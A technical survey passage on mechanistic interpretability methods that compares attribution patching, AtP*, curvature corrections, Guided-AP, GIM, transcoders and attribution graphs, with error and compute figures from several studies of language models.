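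For a smooth metric, an interaction shrinks with the product of the two changes, so halving both changes divides it by about four. This fits the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. When the two prompts of a pair differed only by a singular or plural word, the two patching directions gave rankings of GPT-2 small's heads that correlated at 0.996. With the unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. A prompt pair that differs in one small detail reduces interactions, but it can hide components. When they only swapped the two names, the ranking left out heads that they had found with the unrelated names.

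Redundancy is the clearest example of an interaction that single-component effects don't capture. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The drop was small because of self-repair, with the direct contribution of eight backup heads rising from 0.57 to 1.68. The effect of removing all eleven heads together was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

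They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. Any score computed only from these quantities is therefore the same for both. They instead measure each head's effect twice, in the intact model and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes two forward passes for each candidate.

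To compare methods, they calculated how often a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5.

| Score | Backup ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 0.650 |
| Growth in effect after removing the main heads | 0.941 |
| The same comparison with gradient estimates | 0.938 |

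The backups are hard to find because most methods score components only in the intact model. Linear approximation isn't the cause, since the gradient does almost as well as exact removal when both use the comparison.

To make this comparison, a researcher must already know which components to remove first. The experiments cover attention heads, not MLP neurons. Across twelve further tests, the growth in a head's effect was only weakly related to how much repair the head did, with an average rank correlation of 0.123.

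### AtP* and the problem of cancellation

A component can have two large effects that nearly cancel. This can happen even in a linear model, which has no interactions, but it makes a gradient estimate fragile because a small error in estimating either effect can be as large as the net effect. Kramár and colleagues identified this problem in their study of attribution patching's false negatives, and their modified method, AtP*, includes a correction for it.

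The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and treated every MLP neuron at every token position as a separate component. Separate experiments covered the internal parts of attention heads. In one prompt pair for neurons, the model had to name the country a city is in. The city was Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the other. The neuron experiments also used a pair of unrelated passages and 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an". The metric was the negative log-probability of the clean prompt's next token.

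Each method was scored by how many forward passes it needed to find and verify the components with the largest measured effects. Attribution patching did better than patching random groups of components and than searching through progressively smaller groups, but it missed some important components for two reasons.

The first is saturation. AtP* corrects for it in attention by computing the exact attention weights that result from patching a query or key, then using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Kramár and colleagues suggest a similar correction for scoring the connection from an earlier component to an MLP neuron. It estimates the change in the neuron's pre-activation linearly, applies the activation function exactly, and multiplies the resulting change in activation by the gradient. When the later component is a single neuron, this takes no more multiplications than the ordinary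 estimate.

The other reason is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 5.35 and its indirect effect is −4.35, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 23%, the two estimates cancel and the neuron's score is zero. With a direct effect of 12.2 and an indirect effect of −11.2, a 9% overestimate is enough to make the score zero.

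GradDrop, the part of AtP* that deals with cancellation, disrupts it by leaving out one layer at a time:

1. Run the two forward passes of attribution patching as usual.
2. Choose a layer and run a backward pass in which no gradient flows through that layer's output. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its base-run value.
3. Multiply each component's activation difference by this modified gradient.
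4. Repeat for every layer, so that a model with $L$ layers gives $L$ estimates for each component.
5. Add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by $L-1$.

In symbols, with $\hat I_\ell(n)$ as the estimate for component $n$ when layer $\ell$ is left out,

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because leaving out the component's own layer removes its whole effect and gives an estimate of zero.

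In the example with a direct effect of 5.35, suppose the entire indirect effect passes through one later layer and the model has 36 layers, like Pythia-12B. Leaving out that layer gives an estimate of 5.35, while the other estimates are still zero. The final score is 5.35 / 35, or 0.15. This is far below the true effect of 1, but it may be enough to move the neuron up the list of components to patch.

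GradDrop has little effect on components without cancellation. If only five later layers matter to a component in a 36-layer model, at least 30 of the 36 estimates equal its ordinary score, so the final score is at least 86% of the ordinary one. The main disadvantage is that GradDrop requires an extra backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results can cut this added computation by about half.

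On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. For the three most significant of these neurons, Kramár and colleagues found ratios of direct to total effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect, so the first two ratios are strong evidence of cancellation. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel an indirect one. GradDrop may have improved its rank because two indirect routes through different layers cancelled, but the ratio doesn't measure that kind of cancellation.

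Cancellation depends strongly on the prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single pair but plain attribution patching for neurons when there are many pairs.

GradDrop also does little to find dormant backups. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.665, barely above the 0.650 for plain attribution patching. It blocks gradients through other layers but still computes the remaining gradients in the intact model, where a dormant backup has no effect to recover.

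### Testing for missed components

Because AtP* can still miss components, Kramár and colleagues developed a test that puts an upper limit on the effect of any component outside AtP*'s top results, for example the top 1,024. They patch random groups of the remaining components, including each one with a small probability, such as 1%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that contain it with that of the groups that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect without using a gradient.

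They then use Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, to find the smallest effect size they can rule out for every remaining component. If that size is 0.1 at 99% confidence, the list probably hasn't missed any component with an effect larger than 0.1. Testing more random groups usually lowers this size. For one prompt pair, the test found the largest missed component fairly early.

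The test assumes that the effects within a group roughly add up. If components interact only in pairs, the error in a component's estimate is the probability of inclusion times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With a probability of 1% and interactions that add up to 5, the error is 0.05. Small groups therefore reduce the error, but they are unlikely to contain both a backup and all the components it could replace, so a dormant backup can pass the test and still be essential once those components are removed.

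## Nonlinearity after the patched neuron: curvature corrections and exact checks

Testing random groups can bound the size of a missed effect, but it doesn't correct the estimates. Two newer methods do. One computes the next term of the Taylor expansion, and the other measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the rest.

### The quadratic term and the remainder

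Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the expansion. Zhang and Wang divide everything it drops into two parts:

$$E = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3}{6}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3.$$

Here $E$ is the measured effect minus the estimate, $H$ is the Hessian in the base run, and $L_3$ bounds how quickly the Hessian changes between the base and source values. Halving the change $\delta$ divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so for small changes nearly all the error is quadratic. The formula requires a smooth metric. GELU and SiLU are smooth, but a ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so no finite $L_3$ works for a patch that moves a ReLU's input across zero.

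To check the limit, Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from the curvature at three points along each patch. The limit held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Some failures are unsurprising, because three points can miss where the curvature changes fastest.

### Which nonlinearity causes the error

At a pre-activation, the quadratic term has two sources. By the chain rule,

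$$\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}}{dz_i^2} = \phi''(z_i)\,(w_i\cdot q) + \phi'(z_i)^2\; w_i^{\top}H_m\,w_i,$$

where $H_m$ is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the layer's output. The first term comes from the bend in the neuron's own activation function, and the second from the curvature of everything after the layer.

For example, a squared-ReLU neuron has activation $a = z^2$ for positive $z$. If the metric is $a^2/4$, patching $z$ from 1 to 2 raises it by 3.75, but the gradient estimate is 1. The quadratic term adds 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the curvature of the neuron's activation function and 1 from the curvature of the metric as a function of $a$. The remaining 1.25 comes from higher-order terms.

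Zhang and Wang argue that in real models the curvature after the patched neuron dominates. Across three model families, the size of $d^2\mathcal{L}/dz^2$ was 2 to 66 times that of $\phi''(z)$, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $\tfrac12\phi''(z)\delta^2$ alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that the main error comes from the network's response to the patch, and that fixes aimed at a component's own nonlinearity can't remove it.

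This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the local correction leaves out the factor $w_i\cdot q$. In the example above, it would add 1 instead of 0.5. In a real model, $w_i\cdot q$ can be negative or close to zero, so a correction without it can have the wrong sign or be far too large. The curvature comparison also mixes units, since $\phi''$ describes the neuron's activation and the other quantity a log-probability. Measuring the log-probability in bits instead of nats would raise every ratio by 44%.

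Their results already include a better test. In an ordinary MLP, patching a neuron's pre-activation has the same measured effect as patching its activation, so any difference between the two estimates must come from the neuron's own activation function. These are the median errors before and after adding the quadratic term.

| Model | Site | Gradient estimate | With quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|
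| Pythia-410M | Pre-activation | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M | Neuron activation | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Pre-activation | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Neuron activation | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Moving the estimate from before the activation function to after it removes more than four fifths of the error, though this comparison is approximate because the two sites may not cover exactly the same neurons. The neuron's own activation function therefore seems to cause most of the error for pre-activations. It can't explain the error for neuron activations or attention-head outputs, because those are patched after any nonlinearity within the component.

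Uncorrected estimates at the neuron activation are more accurate than corrected estimates at the pre-activation. The quadratic term barely reduces the small error that remains at the neuron activation, so most of that error must have another source. Possible sources are higher-order terms and rounding, which can matter because a single neuron's effect can be tiny.

### Computing the correction

The corrected estimate simply includes the quadratic term. With $g$ as the gradient in the base run,

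$$\hat I_{\text{HVP}} = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

For an activation with 4,096 entries, $H$ has almost 17 million, but the formula uses only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$. Backpropagation can compute this product without building $H$. One backward pass gives $g$, and a second backward pass from the dot product $g^\top\delta$ gives $H\delta$.

If the change is too large for one expansion, the multi-step version divides it into $K$ equal steps and takes a new gradient and HVP at the start of each:

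$$\hat I_{K} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[g(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\Big], \qquad a_k = a+\frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

Using $K$ steps shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. In the squared-ReLU example, one step gives 2.5 and two steps give 3.41, while the true value is 3.75.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which is the size of the quadratic term relative to the original estimate:

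$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}.$$

A score near zero suggests the estimate is reliable. At a score of 1, the quadratic term is as large as the estimate.

A GELU neuron shows how these formulas can fail. Suppose the rest of the model is linear and the metric equals the neuron's activation.

| Move of the pre-activation | True change | Gradient | One step | Three steps | Reliability score |
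|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 2.11 | −0.25 | 0.84 | 2.14 | 4.4 |
| 2 to −1 | −2.11 | −3.26 | −3.74 | −2.20 | 0.15 |
| −4 to 2 | 1.95 | −0.003 | −0.037 | 2.20 | 11 |

In the second row, one step makes the estimate worse because GELU gets slightly steeper as the input falls from 2, and a single expansion extrapolates that trend. The score is low even though the gradient estimate is 54% too large. In the third row, the score is high, but one step again makes the estimate slightly worse, because neither the slope nor the curvature at −4 reflects the bend nearer zero. Three steps work reasonably well in every row, since some of them start near the bend.

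### Results on attention heads

Most of Zhang and Wang's tests cover attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a share of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
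| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

Five steps remove more than 80% of the error for GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, and five steps bring it back to slightly below its original level. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to activation changes too large for a single expansion. The second row of the GELU table shows a similar case.

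The correction does much less on factual prompts. Going from one step to five should shrink the bound on the remainder by a factor of 25, yet Gemma-2-9B's error stays at 57%. Integrated gradients left a similar error in Gemma-2-2B, so curvature between the two activations is probably not the main source of error there.

### A correction that takes more compute than the answer

Zhang and Wang recommend scoring all components with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only the flagged ones. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens, which attribution patching had ranked far too low, was also flagged, with a reliability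 score of 1.32. One correction step raised its estimate from 0.17 to 0.40, still well short of the true 0.77.

Computing the score also gives the one-step correction, because the score's numerator is twice the size of that correction. Flagging therefore saves compute only if the next stage takes more computation, such as several steps or an actual patch.

For a single component, an actual patch is a better choice than a Hessian-vector product (HVP). The patch takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, while the HVP takes a forward pass and two backward passes and gives an approximation. When Zhang and colleagues timed both on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches run in batches.

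An HVP takes little compute per component only if many components share it. Zhang and Wang describe a version that shifts all components together, computes a single product and reads off each component's part. On Pythia-410M this takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. But each part then includes the component's interactions with all the others. For the metric $a_1a_2$, correcting each neuron separately gives zero because the metric is linear in each factor, while the shared calculation gives each neuron $\tfrac12\delta_1\delta_2$. Zhang and colleagues found that, with all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B included, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times that of its own curvature.

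### Guided-AP: measuring a sample

Zhang and colleagues start from exact measurements instead of derivatives. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on many neurons' errors having the same sign on the same prompt. Its standard form makes 256 exact measurements per layer.

1. Compute attribution patching's estimate for every neuron in the layer.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group.
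3. Take the median of the 64 errors, where an error is the measured effect minus the estimate.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Keep the measured effects and add the median error to every other estimate.

With $S$ as the sample of 64 neurons, an unmeasured neuron $i$ gets

$$\hat I_i + \operatorname{median}_{j\in S}\big(I_j-\hat I_j\big).$$

The median keeps a few badly estimated neurons from distorting the shift. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.90, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.19, which would be far too large a correction for a typical neuron. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

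The natural alternative is to spend the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates and leave the rest uncorrected. Compared with this approach, Guided-AP reduced the average error by the following amounts.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Indirect object | Factual | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
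| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

In Qwen3-32B, the 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The gains are similar to those for Gemma, although the indirect-object figure comes from ten groups of prompts. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates took 6 to 15 times as long to reach Guided-AP's accuracy on this model.

The error was already small before these reductions. On a subset of the factual prompts for Gemma, the relative error was 1.83% for plain attribution patching, 1.73% after patching the largest estimates and 1.23% with Guided-AP. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the shift doesn't improve a shortlist. It matters more when adding up contributions, because a shared error of 0.0001 logits per neuron would total 1.4 logits over 14,336 neurons.

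The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine cases and almost doubled it on Gemma's indirect-object prompts. The gains also depend somewhat on numerical precision. For Gemma, they fell to 10–23% when scored against effects computed with more precise final logits, but measuring the sample at the same precision brought them back to 16–25%.

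Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Gemma-2-9B, using 30 groups of indirect-object prompts. All but the first and last methods corrected or patched only some of the neurons individually.

| Method | Relative error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| Patching the largest AtP* estimates | 1.29% | 3.46 |
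| One-step HVP for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step HVP for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. It was also slightly less accurate than patching the neurons with the largest estimates, which took 2.61 seconds.

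Guided-AP is not always the fastest way to reach a given accuracy. On the indirect-object task, it reached a relative error of 1% 7.9 times as fast as patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On subject-verb agreement, patching just 32 neurons was enough and took about a third as long as Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.20%.

### When errors don't carry over to new prompts

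If a component's error recurs from prompt to prompt, measurements on old prompts could correct estimates on new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of prompts, averaged each measured head's error, and added that average to the head's average estimate on 100 new groups.

On factual prompts, this removed 75% of the error in Qwen3-8B's averages and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B's, without any measurements on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task, it increased Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52% and Qwen3-8B's slightly. The gains on subject-verb agreement were too uncertain to count as an improvement.

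The failure is probably due to how they chose the measurements. They patched each head on prompts where its estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts may differ from the head's average error. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. If a head's average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15.

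They also used past errors to choose which heads to patch on new prompts, and the results were just as mixed. With 16 patches per prompt and the calibration's computation spread over 10,000 prompts, this method left 12% less error than patching the heads with the largest estimates on indirect-object prompts in Qwen3-8B, but 29% more in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual prompts, it left 18–20% more error in both models. For an analysis of only 100 prompts, skipping the calibration and patching more heads was always better. These experiments don't cover MLP neurons, so it is unclear whether neurons' errors recur reliably enough for either use.

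### GIM and joint effects

GIM freezes normalization, halves the gradient through products and softens the attention softmax. It is usually less accurate than attribution patching for single heads. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching identified 46% of the five most important heads, while GIM identified 24%. Yet GIM is very good at choosing connections for a circuit. These results are compatible because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing many components together.

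*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* explains the difference using attention. Let $e_j$ be the score that an attention head gives to token $j$ before the softmax, $s_j$ the resulting attention weight, and $g_j$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial e_j} = s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

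Suppose two tokens each receive half the attention and carry the same information, so their $g$ values are equal. The gradient for each score is then zero. Patching either score alone also has no effect, because the softmax moves the attention to the other token. Lowering both scores moves attention to tokens with different information and changes the output. GIM's higher softmax temperature gives those other tokens more weight in the formula, so the gradient is no longer zero.

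GIM's nonzero score counts as an error in a test of single components, because the exact effect is zero. The score is still useful for building a circuit, because ablating everything outside the circuit removes many connections at once. The *MIB* benchmark evaluates circuits by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A larger area is better, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer can outperform the full model.

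| Method for scoring connections | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, GIM does much better than exact patching, so estimating single effects more accurately could not have matched it. But on *MIB*'s other measure, which ranks connections by absolute score, GIM does only about as well as integrated gradients. The GIM paper suggests that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones.

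The softmax change may not be the main reason for GIM's success. On the tokens of yes-or-no questions, GIM's comprehensiveness score for Gemma-2 2B was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without the softmax change and 0.37 without frozen normalization. Removing the halving had the largest effect.

### Methods compared

Exact patching is the standard for all the other methods, but it too measures one change at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream always carries information around a patched component, so the component can interact with that information. For AtP*, Kramár and colleagues report that the attention correction takes less compute than two forward passes. The compute figures in the table are for one prompt pair.

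| Method | Cost | Error it addresses | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | None | Misses neurons that switch on, and effects that nearly cancel |
| RelP | Same as attribution patching | Poor slopes through normalization and activation functions | Underestimates small changes through gated MLPs |
| GIM | Slightly more than attribution patching | Joint effects that single changes hide | Often inaccurate for single heads |
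| AtP* | Attribution patching, the attention correction and one backward pass per layer | Saturated attention and cancellation | Misses dormant backups |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | About five times attribution patching with five steps | Saturation | Components move together, so scores mix in interactions |
| Integrated gradients for one component | One forward and one backward pass per step, for each component | Curvature along the whole patch | Takes more compute than an exact patch |
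| One-step HVP | One forward and two backward passes per component, or shared by all | The quadratic term | Overshoots on large changes, and mixes in interactions if shared |
| Multi-step HVP | $K$ times the one-step cost | The quadratic term and much of the remainder | Can take longer than patching every neuron |
| Guided-AP on one prompt | Attribution patching and 256 exact patches per layer | Errors that most neurons share | Little benefit if the errors have mixed signs |
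| Guided-AP across prompts | 1,600 exact patches per task, then attribution patching | Errors that recur between prompts | Can increase the error on new prompts |
| Exact patching | One forward pass per component | All approximation error in single effects | Doesn't measure interactions or reveal dormant backups |

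## What a circuit built on linearized MLPs explains

Researchers usually score components to trace the circuit behind a behaviour. MLP layers make this difficult because a connection through thousands of nonlinear neurons has no fixed strength. Some researchers differentiate the layer at one input, some replace it with learned features that have linear connections, and some trace the neurons themselves.

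### Differentiating an MLP to explain a feature

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. Here a feature is a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to write each token's activation vector as a weighted sum of only a few such directions.

Suppose a feature reads an MLP layer's output $m$ through a vector $f$, so that its activation depends on $f\cdot m$. To find what drives the feature, differentiate this number with respect to the layer's input:

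$$v = \frac{\partial (f\cdot m)}{\partial x} = W_{\text{in}}^{\top}\big(\phi'(z)\odot W_{\text{out}}^{\top}f\big).$$

The vector $v$ is the gradient that attribution patching would compute at the layer input if the feature were the metric. The dot product of $v$ with an attention head's output estimates how much the head contributes to the feature. The dot product of $v$ with each token's embedding scores every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any of them.

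In 2024, researchers tried this on five features in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, which have one and two layers. One feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. That token scored highest, but the Hindi letter ह also scored highly. When the researchers put this letter in a prompt, the feature fired, though less strongly. The texts that activated the feature most had not shown this response.

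The method was misleading for a feature that fires on the "'t" in "doesn't". In one example, the linear map put attention's contribution at only 0.34. But when the researchers replaced the attention output with one from a text where the feature was inactive, the feature's activation changed by 1.12.

They also computed $v$ on a text where this feature fired strongly, then added $v$ to the MLP's input at the last word of "The quick brown fox ...", using a different last word each time. If the layer were linear, the feature's score would rise by the same amount every time.

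| Last word | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 |

The vector always changed the score in the right direction, but its effect was twice as large for "dont", which already activated the feature, as for "testing", which didn't.

For a feature in GELU-2L, the gradient was computed on 48 examples. The average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring examples, but 0.11 between those and the 24 lowest-scoring ones. The gradient therefore describes the layer fairly well while the feature is active, but is a poor guide to what would activate the feature in an unrelated text. This resembles saturation in a single neuron.

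Freezing the normalization divisor helped for some features but not others. For a feature that fires on "it is", attributions from the ordinary gradient correlated strongly with the effects of zeroing components, while those with a frozen divisor were useless. For two other features, freezing the divisor worked better.

### Transcoders

The vector $v$ contains $\phi'(z)$, so it has to be recomputed for every input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example of the problem this causes. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt. We still would not know whether English surnames activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

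Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to produce the layer's output from its input while keeping most of its features at zero:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad m \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature $i$ has a vector $e_i$ that it reads from the residual stream and a vector $d_i$ that it writes. The contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

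$$h_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only $h_i$ depends on the prompt, while $d_i\cdot e_j$ is fixed by the transcoders' weights. For example, suppose $d_i\cdot e_j$ is 0.5 and feature $j$ has a bias of −1 and no other inputs. If feature $i$ has an activation of 3, it contributes 1.5, which brings $j$'s pre-activation to 0.5 and switches it on. With the same weight, an activation of 1 contributes only 0.5, and $j$ stays off.

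The transcoder's own nonlinearity, the ReLU, applies at the features and not along the connections between them, so contributions to a feature's pre-activation add up exactly. The ReLU then determines whether the feature fires. For a connection that passes through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's weights and its attention from one token to the other. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this attention as fixed.

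One test of the method was to work out what features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any text that activated them. For one feature, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. This suggested that the feature fires on semicolons in academic citations, such as the one in "(Smith, 2001; Jones, 2005)", and the texts that activated it later confirmed this.

Their second test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. They kept only a few of the transcoder's features in the eleventh MLP layer and zeroed the rest, then did the same with the layer's neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the model's preference for later years than the neurons did. The transcoder's performance fell sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about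 equally. Even without this feature, the transcoder didn't recover the model's full performance.

Using a transcoder makes the connections linear. But the transcoder learns to imitate the layer, so its features and connections may differ from the computation that the original neurons carry out.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model. It used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features, because a single feature can represent a signal that several layers repeat.

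To study one prompt, they build what they call a local replacement model:

1. Replace each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
2. Add the difference between the real output and the reconstruction as a constant, called an error node.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values on this prompt.

The result reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, token embeddings, error nodes and output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

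$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,J_{\ell\to t}\,e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_{s,\ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is what $t$ reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ carries the write forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. No gradient passes through the MLP layers in between, so each edge is a direct effect. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

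Unlike RelP, which sends gradients through frozen MLP layers, this method needs no slope for an activation function. But the transcoders' mistakes remain. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Without error nodes and freezing, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. (The set excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence.)

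Error nodes make the outputs match, but they have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace where their contribution came from. Ameisen and colleagues report that in one example graph, 61% of the tokens' influence on the output passed through features instead of error nodes. In another graph, for a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request.

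An error node also stays constant when other activations change. If a layer writes 10 in some direction and the features reconstruct 8, the error node supplies the other 2. After a patch, the real layer might write 6 and the features might reconstruct 5, so the correct error would be 1, but the error node still adds 2.

The researchers therefore checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the first feature had on the second. They also made identical changes to the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions.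 The researchers suspect this happens because the frozen divisors can't rescale the stream when a change makes it larger or smaller.

### Circuits made of neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of computation to train and introduces errors, both of which could be avoided if the model's own neurons worked as well. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons and found the features better on every measure they used. However, they chose the neurons by how active they were, and Arora and colleagues object that a fair test would apply the same gradient-based tracing to both.

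They ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of subject-verb agreement. For instance, the model had to choose "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they did the following:

1. Score every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, and average the scores.
2. Keep the units with the highest scores and replace all the others with their average activations.
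3. Measure faithfulness on 40 new pairs.
4. Replace only the selected units with averages and measure how much of the preference survives. They call this completeness, and the ideal value is 0.

With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations gave similar results to circuits of MLP output coordinates but were about 100 times smaller. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits. Switching to RelP closed this gap, with about 200 neurons reaching nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

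A neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice toward the 200. The circuit includes only MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running as usual and can carry information between the selected neurons. The result shows that few neurons need their actual values for this task, but it doesn't show that 200 neurons could perform it alone.

The difference between neuron activations and output coordinates could explain an apparent conflict with the RelP paper, in which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced agreement in Pythia-70M. They found that about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Their comparison followed earlier work that, according to Arora and colleagues, used MLP outputs as its neuron baseline. The large difference in model size may also contribute to the conflict.

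For feature circuits in Pythia-70M, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps. It did better than integrated gradients for neurons, and also for features when the researchers removed the autoencoders' error nodes from the attention and MLP layers. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the features depended on information that the autoencoders did not capture.

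Arora and colleagues found the same large advantage for neuron activations over MLP outputs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The advantage also held when they scored Llama's neurons without sentence pairs, using a baseline of zero. They suggest that circuits built from neurons are small because a few neurons score much higher than the rest.

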